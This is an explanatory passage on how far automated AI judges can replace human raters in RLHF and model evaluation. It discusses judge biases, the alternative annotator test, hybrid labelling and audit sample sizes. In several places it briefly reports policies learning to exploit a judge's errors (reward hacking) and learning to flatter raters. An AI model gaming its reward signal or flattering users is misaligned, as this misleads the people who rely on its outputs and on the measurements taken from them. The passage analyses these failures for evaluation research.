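| Preference between chat replies | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Moral judgement of real-life anecdotes | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Abuse in conversations with chatbots | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

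A mixed panel has two people and one automated judge, Gemini, so two of its three pairings include Gemini. On persuasiveness, the two people would still agree with each other at about 0.31, which contributes about 0.10 to the panel's average. The whole panel averaged only 0.06, so Gemini must have agreed with people no more often than chance.

How subjective a task is doesn't reliably predict whether an automated judge can do it. Gemini raised agreement on moral judgements but almost eliminated it on persuasiveness. Every judge also sharply lowered agreement on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge that did well on one task will suit a similar one.

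Specialist work may be even harder to judge automatically. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on executives' decisions, concluded that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work of this kind. However, it tried only one leading model as a judge, so it gives limited evidence about automated judges in general.

### Errors that more votes can't remove

Agreement figures count errors without showing whether they repeat. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them are right with probability

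10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The majority vote of nine raters is right 90% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time looks more accurate than any single rater, but if it always errs on the same 20% of items, repeated queries won't raise its accuracy. Training makes this worse, because the policy can learn to write more of the replies the judge gets wrong.

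Human raters aren't fully independent either. If they all share a misconception that affects 10% of the items, adding more votes won't raise their accuracy above 90%. The case for a pool of human raters is strongest when the raters differ in background and don't see each other's answers.

Position bias is a systematic error that developers can measure easily. Lee and colleagues' largest judge chose the same position after the two responses were swapped in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. In those pairs the choice depends on the order, so a judge that sees one random order is right half the time. The smallest judge can therefore be right in at most 72% of all pairs (44% plus half of 56%), and the largest in at most 91%. Averaging the judgements from both orders removes much of the bias.

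Length bias is harder to remove because people have it too. In the same study, correcting for length cut the RLAIF policy's win rate on summaries by 12 points. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that found AI judges also favour longer answers. A shared bias can raise agreement between people and a judge, so high agreement doesn't rule out length bias.

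AI judges also tend to prefer their own text to other models' text, which Lambert calls self-preference bias. This matters most for small models that learned by distillation, since their replies may resemble the judge's. The bias is hard to measure because the judge's own replies may be better, so a developer needs people to compare the same pairs. If people chose the judge's replies in 50% of pairs and the judge chose them in 60%, the bias would be 10 percentage points. Swapping the order of the replies wouldn't reduce it, but using a judge from another model family might.

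### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to decide whether an automated judge is good enough to replace a human rater. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each match the remaining people.

Suppose Ana calls a reply safe, Ben and Cara call it unsafe, and the judge also calls it unsafe.

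| Left out | Judge matches | Left-out person matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Judge ahead |
| Ben | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Tie |
| Cara | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Tie |

Over 100 items, the judge might come out ahead of Ana on 25, behind her on 20 and level on 55. Counting ties for both sides, the judge does at least as well as Ana on 80% of items, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 75%. If d is Ana's share minus the judge's, s is the standard deviation of the differences on single items and n is the number of items, the test computes

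t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

The margin ε allows for the higher cost of human labels. With d at −0.05, s at about 0.67 and ε at 0.1, t is −2.2. A judge no better than the margin allows would produce a value this low only about 1.4% of the time, so the judge beats Ana. With no margin, t would be −0.7, which could easily be chance. The procedure repeats this for Ben and Cara, corrects for running several tests, and passes the judge if it beats at least half of the people.

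Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With the expert margin, the judge would still beat Ana if the counts were reversed, with 20 items in its favour and 25 in hers. Experts cost more, which is a reason to allow a larger margin, but the larger margin makes the test most lenient where a bad replacement might do the most harm. A developer working on medical advice should probably choose a smaller margin and label more items.

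On nine of the ten datasets, at least one judge passed with some form of prompt, but an overall pass can hide failures on individual aspects. On emotional support for queer youth, every judge passed on sensitivity but all failed on four of the ten aspects. The difficult aspects often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A judge of condolence messages might fail in the same way, recognising kind language but missing what a particular reader needs.

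Omar and colleagues' version doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it suits crowdsourced data. Its margin is 10% of the disagreement among people. For chat preferences, agreement among three people was 0.28, which makes the margin 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, so a mixed panel has to score reliably above 0.208. The panel with Qwen3-8B scored 0.19 and did not pass.

Across 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset, spanning text, images, audio and video, judges passed 35% when asked to reason step by step and 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, Qwen3-8B on 4 of 12, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2 of 12. A judge small enough to run beside the policy with little extra compute therefore needs especially careful testing. A majority vote over different prompts raised the pass rate only from 37% with a plain prompt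 to 41%, perhaps because the same model makes many of the same mistakes under every prompt.

One image dataset had known answers, so the team could check whether the set-ups that passed were accurate. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This check isn't possible on most tasks, and neither test can detect errors that judges and people share. Both tests also use a fixed set of items, but a policy trained against the judge will write new replies, including some that exploit the judge's weaknesses. A judge that passes before training may therefore still give bad verdicts by the end.

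### When raters disagree for good reasons

Both tests assume that what raters have in common is what should be preserved. This makes sense when raters disagree because of carelessness, but they can also disagree without either being mistaken. For example, one may find a joke about religion harmless and another may find it insulting.

RLHF can erase such differences even when every rater labels honestly. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. At β = 0.1, the best policy then makes A about 58 times as likely as B, as it did with the AI label of 0.6 in the constitutional AI example. It writes A 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer B almost never get it. AI labels have the same effect, and the effect is stronger if the judge always labels A the clear winner.

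Omar and colleagues show that an automated judge can pass overall but fail within a particular group of raters. On the chatbot safety dataset, four judges passed when the panels drew on all the raters. When the team repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters.

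A judge can also make labels too consistent. In 49 of the 71 pairings that passed with step-by-step reasoning, members of the mixed panel agreed with each other more than people alone did. Higher agreement is useful for finding one shared answer, but when the aim is to represent different views, it may mean that the judge has replaced a dissenting person with another vote for the majority. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, in which a judge fails if it raises agreement too much.

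Keeping human raters doesn't by itself preserve minority views, because a developer who takes the majority label discards them. Recording who gave each label and reporting results by group both help. Where groups want different things, the developer can let users choose a style or train separate versions, which costs less with a small model than with a large one. Some conflicts remain, such as whether the model should answer a certain question at all, and somebody has to decide those openly.

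### The case against human raters

Human labels are a poor standard in several ways. Even two members of Ziegler and colleagues' team often disagreed about which text was best. Calderon and colleagues list fatigue and misread guidelines among the problems that AI judges avoid. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that cost, delay and disagreement between raters make manual evaluation hard to repeat during training, which matters when a developer wants to test every checkpoint.

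Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. At those prices, 10,000 labels would cost about $10,000 or more from humans and less than $100 from an AI.

*EuroExec* warns that a second group of evaluators would produce different results, and that testing newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. But a developer can rerun an AI judge later, as long as its weights are still available and nobody has changed the prompt.

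People also like replies that agree with them. If raters reward flattery, the reward model learns to score it highly, and the policy learns to flatter. Lambert lists sycophancy, along with wordiness and rigidity, among the results of too much RLHF. Switching to an AI judge may not fix this, because most such judges were also trained on human preferences.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues' results support AI feedback as a viable substitute for human labels, and later papers often cite them that way. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), for example, describes the comparison as validating this substitution. That is fair for the short summaries and helpful chat that Lee and colleagues tested, but their results are much weaker evidence for replacing raters on persuasion or specialist advice.

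Lambert disagrees about the field as a whole, writing that AI feedback "will never fully replace human data, even for evaluation". He points out that companies still treat human data as a major technical advantage. Their spending on human data is indirect evidence, though, and he acknowledges that researchers haven't tested the main explanations for it, such as finer control over a model's behaviour. His practical advice is closer to Lee and colleagues' position than the quotation suggests. He recommends that beginners try AI feedback first, and says larger projects will probably add human feedback later.

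Human labels are noisier and AI labels are more biased, so a developer can use each where its fault does less harm. Lambert cites research in which people label the difficult items and an AI judge labels most of the rest. Miranda and colleagues study this approach in *Hybrid Preferences*.

Suppose an automated judge labels 10,000 pairs and is right on 90% of the 8,000 easy ones and 60% of the 2,000 hard ones, while people are right on 75% of the hard ones. The judge alone would be right 84% of the time, and sending the hard pairs to people would raise this to 87%. At Lee and colleagues' prices of $0.06 per AI label and $0.67 per human label, the mixture would cost about $1,800, compared with $600 for AI labels alone and $6,700 for human labels alone. However, the hard pairs are difficult to find, because the judge's uncertainty will identify some of them but not those on which it is confidently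 wrong.

Xia and colleagues instead use a small human sample to correct all the AI labels. Both the judge and people label the sample, and the difference between their labels gives an estimate of the judge's bias. If the judge prefers the longer reply in 70% of the sample and people prefer it in 55%, the excess is 15 points. Their method applies this idea to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = AI loss on all pairs − (AI loss on the sample − human loss on the sample)

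"AI loss" means the DPO loss computed with the judge's labels, and "human loss" means the same loss computed with people's labels. The bracketed term estimates how far the judge's mistakes distort the training objective. The full method also reweights the sample if its replies came from a different model.

The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over reference replies. Human labels were available for 20% of the pairs, except in the last row.

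| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| DPO, both kinds of label mixed | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| DPO with the correction | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO, human labels for every pair | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered most of the difference, but the test was artificial. The "AI labels" were human labels with 40% flipped at random, so they lacked the repeated bias that real judges have. The team also didn't test DPO on the human 20% alone, so the table doesn't show how much the AI labels added.

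In a more realistic experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model acted as the judge and a 30-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters. The two models agreed on only 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the stronger model labelled everything. No people judged the results, so the method still needs to be tested with real judge errors and human raters.

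### Checking the finished model

The final check on a fine-tuned model needs a measure independent of training, so the judge that supplied the reward can't do it. A reliable program can check tasks with definite answers, but to assess tact or helpfulness the developer needs human raters at some point, even if only to establish how far to trust a second automated judge.

An audit doesn't require many labels. Solving the earlier standard-error formula for n gives the number needed to estimate a proportion p to within a margin m with 95% confidence:

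n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / m²

If an automated judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, measuring that rate to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 246 human labels (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025), which cost $246 at $1 each. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many labels, or about 983. The labelled replies must be a random sample of the replies that matter, and a 5-point margin for each of five user groups requires about 246 labels per group.

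With one human label per item, the audit can't separate the judge's mistakes from the rater's. Having a second person label the same 246 items brings the total to 492 labels and shows how often people agree with each other. Rare harms need separate attention because even if raters find no dangerous reply among the 246, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

A developer can stretch a human sample by combining it with many AI verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as the truth. In the simplest form of this idea, h is the share of good replies that the judge accepts and f is the share of bad replies that it accepts:

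true share of good replies = (share accepted − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If it accepts 76% of all replies, the estimated share of good replies is (0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 80%. But the judge's acceptance rates can change during training. Suppose the policy learns to produce bad replies that the judge accepts, so that the rate for bad replies rises to 50%, and only 60% of the policy's replies are good. The judge then accepts 74% of all replies, and the old rates give an estimate of 77%. The human-rated sample used to measure these rates therefore has to come from the latest policy's replies.

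Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Their result concerns measuring a model's performance and doesn't limit how many labels a judge can save in training.

An AI judge's verdicts help only to the extent that they correlate with the true results. If that correlation is c, the standard correction still needs a share 1 − c² of the labels needed without a judge, even with unlimited AI verdicts. For a model that is right 90% of the time, measuring accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 labels without a judge. The table shows how many of these labels three hypothetical judges would save.

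| Judge's verdicts that are right | Kind of error | c² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Accepts bad answers and rejects good ones equally often | 0.20 | 111 |
| 90% | Only rejects good answers | 0.44 | 77 |
| 98% | Accepts bad answers and rejects good ones equally often | 0.79 | 29 |

The second judge has the most useful pattern of errors possible at 90% accuracy, yet it saves less than half of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues found savings below even the theoretical limit in their experiments.

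The limit matters most for the newest large models, which may be better than any available judge. A small policy often has a much stronger model as its judge, as in the last row, so larger savings are possible. A developer can check the judge's accuracy on maths against known answers, but needs human labels to tell whether the larger model is the better judge of tact.
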